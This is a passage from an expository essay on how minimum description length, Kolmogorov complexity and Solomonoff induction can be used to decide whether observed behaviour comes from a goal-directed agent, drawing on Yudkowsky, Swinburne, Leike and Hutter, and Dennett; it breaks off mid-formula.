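# Compression and universal induction as tools for identifying other agents

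## Description length and universal induction as ways of choosing between models

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is something that has goals and beliefs and acts on them. An observer can't see goals or beliefs directly, and must infer from a record of behaviour, or just a stream of measurements, whether an agent helped produce the data. One family of methods treats this inference as a data compression problem. The observer compares explanations by how short a description of the data each allows, and accepts that an agent is present if the shortest description includes one.

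Two theories make this idea exact. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed the minimum description length principle (MDL), which uses codes that a statistician can actually compute. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed universal induction, which uses every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Both are general rules for choosing between models of any data, and we need to understand them before we can ask how well they identify things with goals.

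### Three questions about a moving dot

Suppose the data are the successive positions of a dot on a screen, and an observer asks whether the dot is an agent. The dot is already distinguished from its surroundings, and the observer compares two hypotheses about it. An agent hypothesis explains the movements by a goal that the dot pursues more or less competently, such as reaching the corner. A device hypothesis explains them by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, with no goal, such as turning left whenever the dot touches an edge.

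Without the dot, the observer has only the raw brightness of every point on the screen at each moment, and the question becomes whether there is an agent anywhere in the record. Nobody has said which points belong together or where a body ends and its environment begins, so the observer has to find a candidate agent as well as judge it.

An observer who has concluded that the dot is an agent may still want to know its goal. The hypotheses then all include an agent and differ only in the goal (the corner, the warm patch near the corner, distance from a second dot). A method can be good at telling agents from devices but poor at identifying goals, because very different goals may lead to the same movements.

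### Code length and probability

In information theory, a code gives each possible set of data its own string of bits, called a codeword, from which a recipient can recover the data exactly. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the recipient can read one after another without separators. A prefix code cannot give every set of data a short codeword. A one-bit codeword uses up half of all possible strings, because no other codeword can begin with that bit. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and an L-bit codeword uses up a fraction 2^−L. These fractions cannot add up to more than 1, a limit called the Kraft inequality.

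Positive numbers that add up to no more than 1 can serve as probabilities, so every code that encodes data x in L(x) bits corresponds to a probability distribution in which x has probability 2^−L(x). Conversely, every distribution p yields a code in which x takes −log₂ p(x) bits, apart from rounding to a whole bit. For example, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace MDL's way of scoring hypotheses to this correspondence.

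The simplest use of it is the two-part code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the rule as follows: choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data D with the hypothesis's help. In Bayesian terms L(H) is the negative logarithm of the prior probability of H, and L(D | H) the negative logarithm of the probability that H gives to the data. Their sum is the negative logarithm of the product, and the product is what Bayes's rule compares. If one hypothesis has a total k bits shorter than another, the odds in its favour are therefore 2^k to 1. Ten bits make odds of about a thousand to one, twenty bits about a million to one.

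Grünwald illustrates the balance between the two terms by fitting curves to points on a graph. For any n points, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all of them, leaving no errors to encode, but its n coefficients take many bits to describe. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors. The total is smallest somewhere in between, for a fairly simple curve that fits fairly well. Explanations by goals need the same balance, because with enough ingenuity one can devise a goal that accounts for every movement of the dot. Such a contrived goal takes more bits to describe, which increases L(H).

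### A worked example

Suppose an animal turns left at a fork on 80 of 100 occasions, and we record each left turn as a one and each right turn as a zero. If each turn is like the toss of a fair coin, every sequence of 100 turns has probability 2^−100, so the data take 100 bits to encode. This hypothesis has no adjustable parameters, so there are no parameter values to add to the description.

If the coin is biased, with a probability of 0.8 for a one, each one takes −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits and each zero takes −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. Eighty ones and twenty zeros take 72.2 bits. The recipient also has to know the figure 0.8, so the message must include it. A sample of n observations can fix a probability only to within about 1/√n, or a tenth here, so there is little point in distinguishing more than about ten values of the bias. Naming one of ten values takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, which brings the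 total to 75.5 bits. This is 24.5 bits shorter than the 100 bits needed with a fair coin, which corresponds to odds of more than twenty million to one in favour of the biased coin.

The 3.3 bits added for the biased coin come from a general formula given by Grünwald and Roos. For well-behaved models with k adjustable parameters, the description length of n observations exceeds that of the best-fitting member of the model by (k/2) log n plus a constant. This penalty grows slowly, while the number of bits saved by capturing a real regularity grows in proportion to the data. If the animal had turned left 60 times out of 100, the biased coin would have needed 97.1 + 3.3 = 100.4 bits, slightly more than the fair coin's 100. With 600 left turns out of 1,000, the biased coin would have needed 24 bits fewer than the fair coin.

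An exact code gives the same total. The sender first states how many ones there are, which is a choice among 101 possibilities and takes 6.66 bits, and then states which of the sequences with 80 ones occurred, which takes another 68.86 bits, for a total of 75.52. A forecaster can reach the same total without a code by using Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after m ones in t observations, the probability of another one is (m + 1)/(t + 2). Her log loss on each outcome is −log₂ of the probability she gave it, and her cumulative log loss after the hundredth observation is 75.52 bits, regardless of the order of the ones and zeros.

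For any distribution, the logarithmic losses on successive predictions add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, which is its code length. Grünwald and Roos credit Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid, both writing in 1984, with seeing that the model that compresses the data best is therefore the one that would have predicted each item best from the items before it. An agent hypothesis that makes past behaviour intelligible is thus preferred only if it reduces the total loss from predicting each next move by more bits than it takes to state the goal.

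### Kolmogorov complexity

The biased coin was the better of only two models considered. If the sequence had consisted of four ones and a zero, repeated, it would still have contained 80 ones in 100, but a one-line rule would have described it far more briefly than any coin model could. Using computer programs as the descriptions allows for every such regularity at once. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts when run on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine.

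Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than one containing the whole string. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but is otherwise random. Its shortest description is between the other two in length, at about 7,200 bits, based on the entropy of a coin with that bias.

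Compression is evidence of structure because few strings can be compressed. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so on any machine, fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

The definition mentions a particular machine, and one might worry that K(x) is as arbitrary as the choice of a programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines A and B there is a constant c such that

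|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is because one can write an interpreter for B's language in A's language. Any program for B then runs on A when preceded by the interpreter, so the shortest program for x on A is longer than the shortest on B by at most the interpreter's length. The same holds with A and B swapped. The constant does not depend on x, and it hardly matters compared with the length of a very long record. It may be large compared with a short one, so the choice of reference machine is again a problem when asking how many bits it takes to describe an agent.

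A more serious limit is that no program can compute K. Suppose some program could. We could then use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first string whose K exceeds a billion bits. The second program is only a few lines longer than the first. If it is under a billion bits long, it has printed a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, we can replace the billion with a large enough number, which adds very little to the program's length, and reach the same contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

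K cannot be computed exactly, but any lossless compressor gives an upper bound on it, which is the length of the compressed data plus the length of the program that decompresses them. Finding a short description therefore proves that the data have structure, but failing to find one does not prove that they have none, since a shorter description may exist that nobody has tried. This matters for detecting agents because the untried description may be one that refers to an agent's goals.

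### The universal prior and the dominance bound

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a single program, the shortest one that outputs a given sequence. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, derived prior probabilities for Bayesian prediction from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output the sequence. The paper offers several models of induction but, as he acknowledges, few rigorous results. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, gives a compact version of the current construction.

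A hypothesis is a program that takes in the bits observed so far and returns a probability for the next one. Multiplying its successive probabilities gives the probability p(x) that the program assigns to a whole sequence x. (A program that fails to halt contributes nothing.) The universal prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and the reasoner's own probability for x is the weighted sum over all programs:

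M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p) · p(x).

To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares M for the sequence continued by a one with M for the sequence continued by a zero. A reasoner who could do this for everything observed so far would be a universal inductor. The programs must form a prefix code, which keeps their weights from summing to more than 1. If "0", "1" and "01" were all valid programs, their weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 5/4.

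Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see the universal prior as reconciling two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham is remembered for advising that we keep only the simplest. The universal prior gives some weight to every consistent theory and more weight to the simpler ones.

Yudkowsky argues for giving shorter programs more weight without assuming that the world is simple. Infinitely many programs must share a total probability of 1, so no more than a hundred can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, no more than a thousand can have 0.1 per cent or more, and so on. If each level of complexity contains finitely many programs, then for any threshold, there is a level beyond which every program has a probability below it. The argument is sound, but it proves less than the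 universal prior needs. It shows that very complex hypotheses must eventually be improbable, but not that program length is the right measure of complexity. As the sceptic in the dialogue objects, the argument would work equally well for any other way of counting complications.

The better case for the universal prior lies in what it guarantees. Since M(x) is a sum of positive terms, it is at least as large as any one of them. For every program p,

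M(x) ≥ 2^−L(p) · p(x),

and taking negative logarithms turns this into

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + L(p).

The left side is the universal inductor's cumulative log loss, and the right side is the program's cumulative log loss plus the program's length. So the inductor's total loss exceeds that of any computable hypothesis by at most the length of that hypothesis in bits, however long the sequence grows. Yudkowsky applies this dominance bound to the innate wiring of a human infant, which he puts at up to 75 megabytes. As a program for predicting what the infant will see, that wiring can beat the universal inductor by at most 75 megabytes (600 million bits) of log loss over a lifetime. Each time the inductor gives what actually happens half the probability that the infant's program gave it, this uses up one bit of that allowance.

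The bound holds for any data, and for programs that model agents as well as for any others. If the best way to predict a stream of observations is to assume that a certain creature is pursuing a certain goal, and a program of L bits can express that assumption, the universal inductor will predict almost as well, with a total extra loss of at most L bits. The bound limits only the total, so all of the extra loss could fall on the early observations, which may be the only ones in a short record.

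Someone with the inductor's forecasts, however good, would also need a further criterion to conclude that an agent is present. M is a sum over infinitely many programs, many of which make the same forecasts through different internal workings, and nothing in the sum marks which programs describe a creature and which describe a mechanism.

No one can calculate those forecasts exactly, because M, like K, is uncomputable. One can approximate M by running every program of up to N bits for up to N steps, and then raising N. The sum slowly rises, but one can never tell how much is missing, because a short program that has not yet produced any output may turn out to fit the data perfectly.

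### One model or all of them

Solomonoff's theory thus keeps every model and cannot be computed. Practical methods give up generality so that they can run on a computer and choose a model. According to Grünwald, they use description methods less expressive than a full programming language. These are restricted enough that one can always find the shortest description they allow, and rich enough to capture the regularities one expects, though they will miss some others.

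The earliest of these methods came from the study of classification. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) treated a classification of objects as a way to encode their attributes economically, so the best classification is the one that gives the shortest encoding. They wrote a program called SNOB for the University of Sydney's KDF 9 computer, and its first results agreed well with conventional taxonomy. They could evaluate a grouping without labelled examples, and a search for agents in an unmarked scene has to do something similar.

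Wallace and his co-workers developed the idea into the minimum message length principle (MML), a Bayesian method. The prior expresses the investigator's real degrees of belief, and the message always specifies one model fully, including its parameter values, before encoding the data.

MDL dates from Rissanen's 1978 paper *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. According to Grünwald and Roos, the paper introduced the name and analysed the two-part code for models with adjustable parameters. Accounts differ on how much Solomonoff influenced Rissanen. Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Rissanen himself said that he built on Solomonoff's work.

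MDL and MML are similar methods and often give close results in practice, but they now differ on whether the message must state the parameter values. MML still requires this. Modern MDL usually compares whole families of hypotheses (all biased coins, say) by giving each family a single code, which compresses the data well whenever some member of the family does. The standard choice is the normalised maximum likelihood code. For each possible sequence, it takes the probability under the member of the family that fits that sequence best. These numbers add up to more than 1, so it divides each of them by their sum. The logarithm of the sum is the family's complexity, which is the number of extra bits the code needs because the family can fit so many different sequences.

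For biased coins and 100 observations, the normalised code uses 3.7 bits more than the best-fitting coin on every record, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. It encodes the record of the animal at the fork in 75.9 bits. The code that begins by stating the number of ones needs only 75.5 bits for that record, 3.3 more than the best-fitting coin, but its excess would rise to 6.7 bits on a record of 100 ones.

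Complexity in this sense can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two laws that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to its felt intensity, Stevens's y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b). Both have two parameters. The researchers generated noisy samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, although it had generated none of the data. It can fit a wider range of data patterns, so MDL gives it a larger complexity penalty. Similarly, a family of agent hypotheses in which only the goal can vary may look simple and still be flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

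Both MDL and MML choose from a list of models that someone has drawn up, and either can mislead when no model on the list is true. They differ on what the choice means. For Bayesians like Wallace, as for Solomonoff, code lengths represent degrees of belief, so a lead of 24.5 bits means odds of more than twenty million to one that the coin is biased. Rissanen rejected that reading. In his view, as Grünwald presents it, there is no true distribution for a model to match. Models are languages for describing useful properties of the data, and preferring the simpler one is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Grünwald and Roos likewise allow a statistician to favour a simple model without believing in it, in the hope that it will predict well from little data.

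If describing the movement of the dot on the screen in terms of goals takes fewer bits than the alternatives, a Bayesian can conclude that the dot very probably has a goal, while a follower of Rissanen would conclude only that this is the shortest description of its movement found so far.

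## What it costs to suppose that an agent is there

An observer who explains the dot's movements by a goal has to describe the agent as well as the goal. The more bits this takes, the more evidence the explanation needs. According to a well-known argument, it takes a very large number of bits, because minds are among the most complicated things we know of.

### The witch and the thunder god

Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* (2007) begins with a joke by the novelist Robert Heinlein. If the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the facts, Heinlein replied, then the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The sentence is short, and no fact contradicts it. Yudkowsky's case against it, and against agents as explanations of nature, rests on four premises:

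1. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that produces what it describes, and not the length of an English sentence.
2. Words like "witch" and "angry" are short in English because speaker and listener already share a model of minds.
3. A program that simulates an emotional mind is far longer than one that simulates Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism.
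4. Each extra bit in a hypothesis has to be repaid by at least a doubling of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data.

It follows that an explanation by an agent needs far more evidence than an explanation by physical law that fits equally well.

Yudkowsky shows how a short word can hide a long description by abbreviating the whole sentence about the witch to "Fnord". The explanation is no simpler, because the listener must first learn what "Fnord" stands for, and "witch" is an abbreviation of the same kind. Thor's anger seemed to the Norse a simple cause of lightning because people have a built-in vocabulary for anger. Maxwell's equations take much longer to explain, because that vocabulary doesn't cover calculus.

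We weigh extra bits against better fit, as in the two-part code. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. A program that stores exactly this sequence fits it 64 times better than a fair coin does, but storing six outcomes takes six bits, which lowers the program's prior probability by a factor of 64. The two factors cancel, so storing the sequence gives the program no advantage. If storing an outcome took less than one bit, we would have to conclude that every fair coin is rigged.

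The witch and the thunder god fail as explanations for different reasons. If a coin produces 0101010101, the accuser has to say that the lady is a witch and that she made the coin come out 0101010101. Supposing a witch doesn't reduce L(D | H), because the sequence still takes as long to describe as it did without her, so it would lengthen the message even if "witch" took a single bit. Supposing a thunder god might reduce L(D | H). If Thor struck only people who had broken an oath, a list of oath-breakers would shorten the record of lightning strikes considerably. The objection to Thor is that his own description, whose length is L(H), is too long.

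In the comments on *Occam's Razor*, one reader objected that supposing a witch does shorten the message, because a model of witches ought to make a simple sequence like 01010101 more probable than a disorderly one. Yudkowsky replied that the sender would then transmit the accusation, a program for the pattern and the coded data, and might as well leave out the accusation. His reply is right for a single sequence but less convincing for a long and varied record. If the same woman interfered with coins, cattle and the weather, a single statement of what she wanted could shorten the description of all three, and it might be shorter than the separate programs for each pattern combined.

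Another reader noticed that the argument depends heavily on the word "emotional" in the premise about simulating a mind. Human emotions contain many details that accumulated through evolution, so a program for them is surely long. But if intelligence has a simple mathematical basis, a mind without human emotions could have a short program, and the universal prior would then give an intelligent god an appreciable probability.

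### The simplicity of an unlimited person

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a conclusion of this kind without using programs. In *The Existence of God* he argues that theism is a very simple hypothesis, because it supposes a single entity of a familiar kind, a person, and sets no limits on that person's power, knowledge or freedom. A finite limit would raise the question of why it has one value and not another, and a hypothesis without limits avoids that question. Swinburne finds the same preference in science, where an infinite or zero quantity counts as simpler than an arbitrary number in between. He also holds that God's goodness needs no separate assumption, because a being who knows what is good and isn't swayed by irrational desires will do it.

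A critic who measures simplicity by program length will answer that "person" is another "Fnord". The only persons we know depend on very complex brains, and removing the limits on a person's abilities doesn't remove the machinery that makes him a person. But Swinburne's God has no brain, and Swinburne regards explanation by a person's intentions and powers as basic, not as a summary of some underlying mechanism. Anyone who measures God's complexity by the length of a simulation has assumed that a mind is a computation, which Swinburne denies, so the disagreement about God rests on an earlier one about how to measure simplicity.

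Theism also has a better case on the critic's own measure than the comparison with brains suggests. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that puts a universal prior on all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it in a few lines of mathematics. No program can carry out this definition exactly, but a version with limited computing time would still be short. A description of a human reasoner would be far longer, because it would have to include the particular limits of human memory and attention. The theory that Swinburne's critics use therefore gives some support to his idea that limits are what make a mind complex.

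The few lines leave out what the agent wants, since AIXI takes its rewards from outside. A participant in the readers' discussion argued similarly that specifying a god's mind is not enough, because the god must also want the world to behave as electromagnetism describes. If the only way to specify that wish is to write down Maxwell's equations, the god's program contains the physicist's program and something more, so it is always longer.

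Theism could escape this if a short program could state what makes a world good, and the laws of physics followed as the best available. Theism would then compress the laws, and the critic would have to accept it. Nobody has such a derivation. Swinburne makes the weaker claim that a good God has reason to make an orderly world with embodied creatures who can choose between good and evil. This might remove some bits from the description of the laws, but most of their content would still have to be stated, and nobody knows how many bits a definition of goodness would add. The critic is ahead on program length, because both descriptions have to include the physics and no one has yet shown that adding a god saves enough bits to offset the ones it adds.

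### Agents that a model already contains

The Norse, another reader of the essay remarked, already knew about human beings, so any model they had of their world had to include angry agents somewhere. If so, it's wrong to charge Thor for the whole of a mind. The relevant quantity is a conditional complexity, K(agent | model), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the agent when it receives the rest of the model as input. Apart from a small correction,

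K(model and agent) = K(model) + K(agent | model),

so an observer who has already accepted the model needs evidence only for the last term.

The hypothesis that somebody lives next door takes few bits, even though a neighbour's brain is as complicated as a thunder god's would be. Physical laws and initial conditions that we accept on other grounds have already led to billions of brains, and to streets of houses with people in them. If nine houses out of ten are occupied, the hypothesis that somebody lives next door takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits and the hypothesis that nobody does takes 3.3 bits, so the explanation without an agent is the longer one. Even picking out one particular person from eight billion takes only 33 bits, a small instance of the information needed to point to one system inside a described world.

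The calculation is different for Thor. His brain could be that of an ordinary Norseman, copied from the model using few extra bits. But nothing in the accepted laws leads from a man's anger to an electrical discharge several kilometres above him, so the hypothesis has to add a law that does. The known laws describe charges and fields, whereas a law about anger must specify how to tell from the arrangement of matter in a brain whether its owner is angry, which takes many bits. The hypothesis would not need this law if Thor made lightning with a very large generator, because the known laws already cover that.

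Brains are remote consequences of the laws of physics, not parts of those laws that another hypothesis can reuse directly. To reuse one, a program must simulate billions of years of its world's history and then find a brain in the result. This makes the program slow, but its length doesn't depend on its running time. The only extra bits are the instructions for finding the brain, which can be much shorter than a description of a brain written from scratch.

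A conditional complexity depends on what the observer already accepts. A villager in Norway a thousand years ago had no equations for electricity, but he knew of many events that people and animals had caused. For him the alternative to Thor was a mindless force just as far from anything in his experience, and it's not obvious that the force was the simpler assumption. One of the essay's critics concludes that the thunder god was a reasonable theory that failed when people investigated lightning, and that Occam's razor had little to do with its failure. This seems right about the assumption that the god had a mind, but his power to throw lightning was an extra assumption for the Norse too.

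### The break-even point

Suppose that an agent hypothesis is L bits longer than the best device hypothesis, given everything else in the model, and that it saves s bits on each observation on average. The two hypotheses draw level after n observations, where

n = L / s.

If a hypothesis is 500 bits longer than its rival but encodes each observation in 0.2 fewer bits, their total lengths are equal after 2,500 observations. After another 50 observations, the longer hypothesis has a total ten bits shorter than its rival's, which gives odds of about a thousand to one in its favour.

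A saving of 0.2 bits means that the agent hypothesis gives each observation about 15 per cent more probability than its rival. For example, if a creature repeatedly chooses between two paths, a hypothesis that predicts the choice with 76 per cent reliability saves 0.2 bits per choice over one that does no better than chance. This advantage is easy to notice, but it takes a long time to make up for the initial 500 bits. After 1,000 choices, the agent hypothesis is still 300 bits behind, although it has predicted better throughout. A Bayesian who accepts these figures must then regard it as almost certainly false, even if it is true.

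Conditional complexity matters because describing a mind from nothing could take far more bits. If it took the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky allows for an infant's innate wiring, we would need three billion observations, at the same saving per observation, to offset the length of the description. At one observation per second, that would take 95 years, compared with 42 minutes for the 500-bit hypothesis.

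The break-even point is equally sensitive to s, the number of bits saved per choice, which depends on the rival hypothesis. Saving 0.2 bits per choice is easy when the rival is a coin flip. But a device hypothesis that records the creature's habits may predict nearly as well as the agent hypothesis. If this reduces the saving to 0.02 bits, the break-even point moves to 25,000 observations. If the device hypothesis comes to predict exactly as well, the saving stops, and an agent hypothesis that hasn't yet recovered its 500 bits never will.

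### A language in which agents are cheap

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. A programming language could have a built-in instruction called "agent", which takes a goal and returns behaviour that pursues it competently. The hypothesis that took 500 extra bits might take only 20 in this language, and 100 observations would be enough to offset them. After 1,000 observations, an observer using this language would accept the agent, while an observer using the first language would reject it from the same data, even though neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

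Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the general form of the difficulty, which is that the simplicity of a hypothesis depends on which operations the language takes as primitive. In an ordinary language, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. On some universal machines the second program is shorter, and a reasoner who uses such a machine may expect a 1 after ten 0s. Neth calls these machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

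A language with minds among its primitives need not be gruesome. The critic who defended the Norse calls English a "fine choice" of reference language because it contains a useful bias about its speakers' environment. People who switched to description lengths on a Turing machine would do badly in daily life, where other people cause much of what happens to them. If this is right, Yudkowsky's first premise needs more support than the formal theory provides. The theory requires only that the language be universal, and English with a programming manual added would be.

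Yudkowsky replies that, by the invariance theorem, the choice of machine changes description lengths by at most a constant. A similar limit holds for prediction, since *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the dominance bound for any weighted mixture of predictors. If one machine gives the agent hypothesis a weight of 2^−500 and another gives it 2^−20, the reasoner's extra log loss is at most 500 bits with the first and 20 bits with the second, and neither limit grows with more data. Neth adds that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge as evidence accumulates, provided that each prior is normalised into a probability distribution.

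But the constant may be larger than all the evidence an observer will ever have. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, can easily take many thousands of bits, while the biased-coin hypothesis in the worked example had an advantage of 24.5 bits. Sterkenburg points out that the order in which we choose the machines and the sequence matters. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, their complexities per symbol converge. But for a sequence fixed in advance, the difference between the complexities that two machines assign to it "can be literally anything". Someone who asks whether a dot on a screen is an agent has a fixed sequence. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about prediction errors. A reasoner who uses the universal prior to predict a deterministic sequence makes at most K(x) errors, but if the shortest program is longer than m bits,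 this bound doesn't rule out getting all of the first m predictions wrong.

Even a small constant can do harm when a reasoner acts as well as predicts. Leike and Hutter take an arbitrary rule of conduct and construct a universal prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that enforces it. While AIXI obeys the rule, everything happens as it would under an ordinary universal prior, but if AIXI ever breaks the rule, its reward is zero forever. Obedience produces no evidence against the threat, because the threatening environment and the ordinary one behave identically until AIXI first disobeys. AIXI therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects obedience to bring more than some small reward ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.001, the interpreter that runs the ordinary machine on the distorted one is only about ten bits long. The distortion adds at most about ten bits to the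 total log loss in prediction, but it can determine what AIXI does for the rest of its existence. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior and describe the threat as a fear of hell. They don't say that an agent administers the punishment, but a reasoner with such a prior could easily attribute it to a god.

Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of reference machine affects which agents count as competent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum. This measure therefore can't provide a neutral standard of competence for an agent hypothesis, which explains behaviour as the more or less competent pursuit of a goal.

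Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to rule out the bad machines as unnatural. He treated a transition from one machine to another as more likely when the interpreter was shorter, and looked for a stable distribution over all machines. That distribution would have singled out the natural machines, but it doesn't exist. Another proposal admits only machines that can simulate some standard machine with a short interpreter, and that the standard machine can simulate with an equally short one. This limits how much anyone can build into the language, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

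Sterkenburg concludes more generally that varying the machine yields the same class of universal priors as varying the weights in a mixture of hypotheses, as long as the weights are computable. To choose a machine on which minds have long programs is therefore to assume from the start that minds are improbable. The proofs that universal induction predicts well don't help to justify that assumption, because they use only dominance, which holds whether programs for minds are short or long on the chosen machine. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg had already rejected the argument that simplicity must lead to the truth because a predictor biased toward simplicity is reliable. If he is right, Yudkowsky's argument shows how long a program a mind needs in languages that physicists and programmers find natural, and the case for using those languages has to come from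 experience with the predictions made in them.

Universal priors converge in the long run, but Neth objects that nobody can use one, because they are uncomputable. Real observers must use computable approximations, and these may not converge. Neth relies on an argument by Hilary Putnam that, for any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence that at each step does the opposite of what the predictor considers more likely. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives it probability zero. A different approximation may give it a positive probability, so the two can disagree about which sequences are possible, and the theorem that guarantees convergence then no longer applies. By a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that Neth cites, at least one of the two must then give some positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. Requiring all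 approximations to rule out the same sequences would mean excluding some computable patterns before seeing any data, which universal induction was meant to avoid. Two people who watch the same dot, one using a language in which agents have short descriptions and the other using a language in which they have long ones, therefore have no general guarantee that they will agree if they watch for longer.

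## When a goal describes behaviour more briefly than a mechanism

Two observers who use different languages may disagree about how many bits it takes to describe an agent, but each can still compare the lengths of the dot's descriptions in their own language. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) had already argued in *True Believers* that whether a system has beliefs depends on how useful it is to describe it that way. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour.

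### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction. An observer who takes the physical stance calculates what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, whatever it is made of. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

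This strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. Dennett extends it to clams, chess computers, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told him he had protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes takes a second-best path by mistake. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and Dennett would accept that some people were "astrological systems" if it worked on them, but as far as he knows there are no such people.

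The lightning example suggests that useful prediction is too weak a test. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks what the goal adds to the mechanism. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and a desire for food covers just those cases, while no single chemical explanation does. In a thermostat, one mechanism may explain every closing of the switch, in which case the goal of keeping the room at 65 degrees unites nothing that the mechanism doesn't already.

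### Real patterns

A decade after *True Believers*, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used compression to say when a pattern is really there. His examples are frames made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. Each row alternates blocks of ten black and ten white dots, so the frame shows five black bars. Random noise is then added, in amounts that vary from frame to frame. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description of them is more efficient than that, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

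Suppose a quarter of the dots are wrong. Naming one position out of 900 takes 9.8 bits, so a list of the 225 errors would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 bits of the raw frame. A better code gives each dot a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and needs only about 730 bits, plus a few for the bars themselves. By Dennett's criterion the bars are real at this level of noise, but an observer who knew only how to list errors would conclude that they weren't.

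Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in the errors, so his pattern is more complicated but leaves fewer of them. The minimum description length principle would choose the pattern with the shorter total description, but Dennett refuses to choose, because both men are getting rich. Jones may be getting richer, since his predictions take less work and he can place more bets. Similarly, two interpreters of one person might attribute different beliefs to her and predict her behaviour equally well, even if they disagreed about a matter of life and death.

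A description can reduce the computation needed for a prediction without being shorter, and Dennett's best-known example is mainly about computation. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off. In principle, one can build a universal computer in this grid from roughly ten trillion cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who realises this can predict what the array will do next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Dennett calls the scale of compression stupendous. But once the starting configuration has been stated, the rule fixes everything that follows, so a complete description of a million generations needs only the configuration,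 the rule and the number of generations, and adding a goal can't make it shorter. The goal helps an observer who doesn't know the starting configuration or doesn't have time to do the calculation.

*The intentional stance* imagines Martians who predict all human behaviour from physics, and argues that they would still miss perfectly objective patterns that can be described only by treating people as believers. That may well be so, but code length would give the Martians no reason to look for these patterns, because their physics makes no prediction errors that positing a goal could reduce.

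Observers who know less than the Martians can save bits by using the intentional stance. Dennett estimates that it usually eliminates only ninety per cent of the legal moves in chess. If the remaining moves are equally likely, that saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per move compared with a random choice among all legal moves. If the agent hypothesis takes 500 extra bits to describe, the savings offset them in about 150 moves.

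### Measuring goals with gzip

If a shorter description is the mark of a pattern, one might try to measure goal-directedness by compression alone. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, define the apparent goal-directedness of a sequence of observations S as

l(S) − Z(S),

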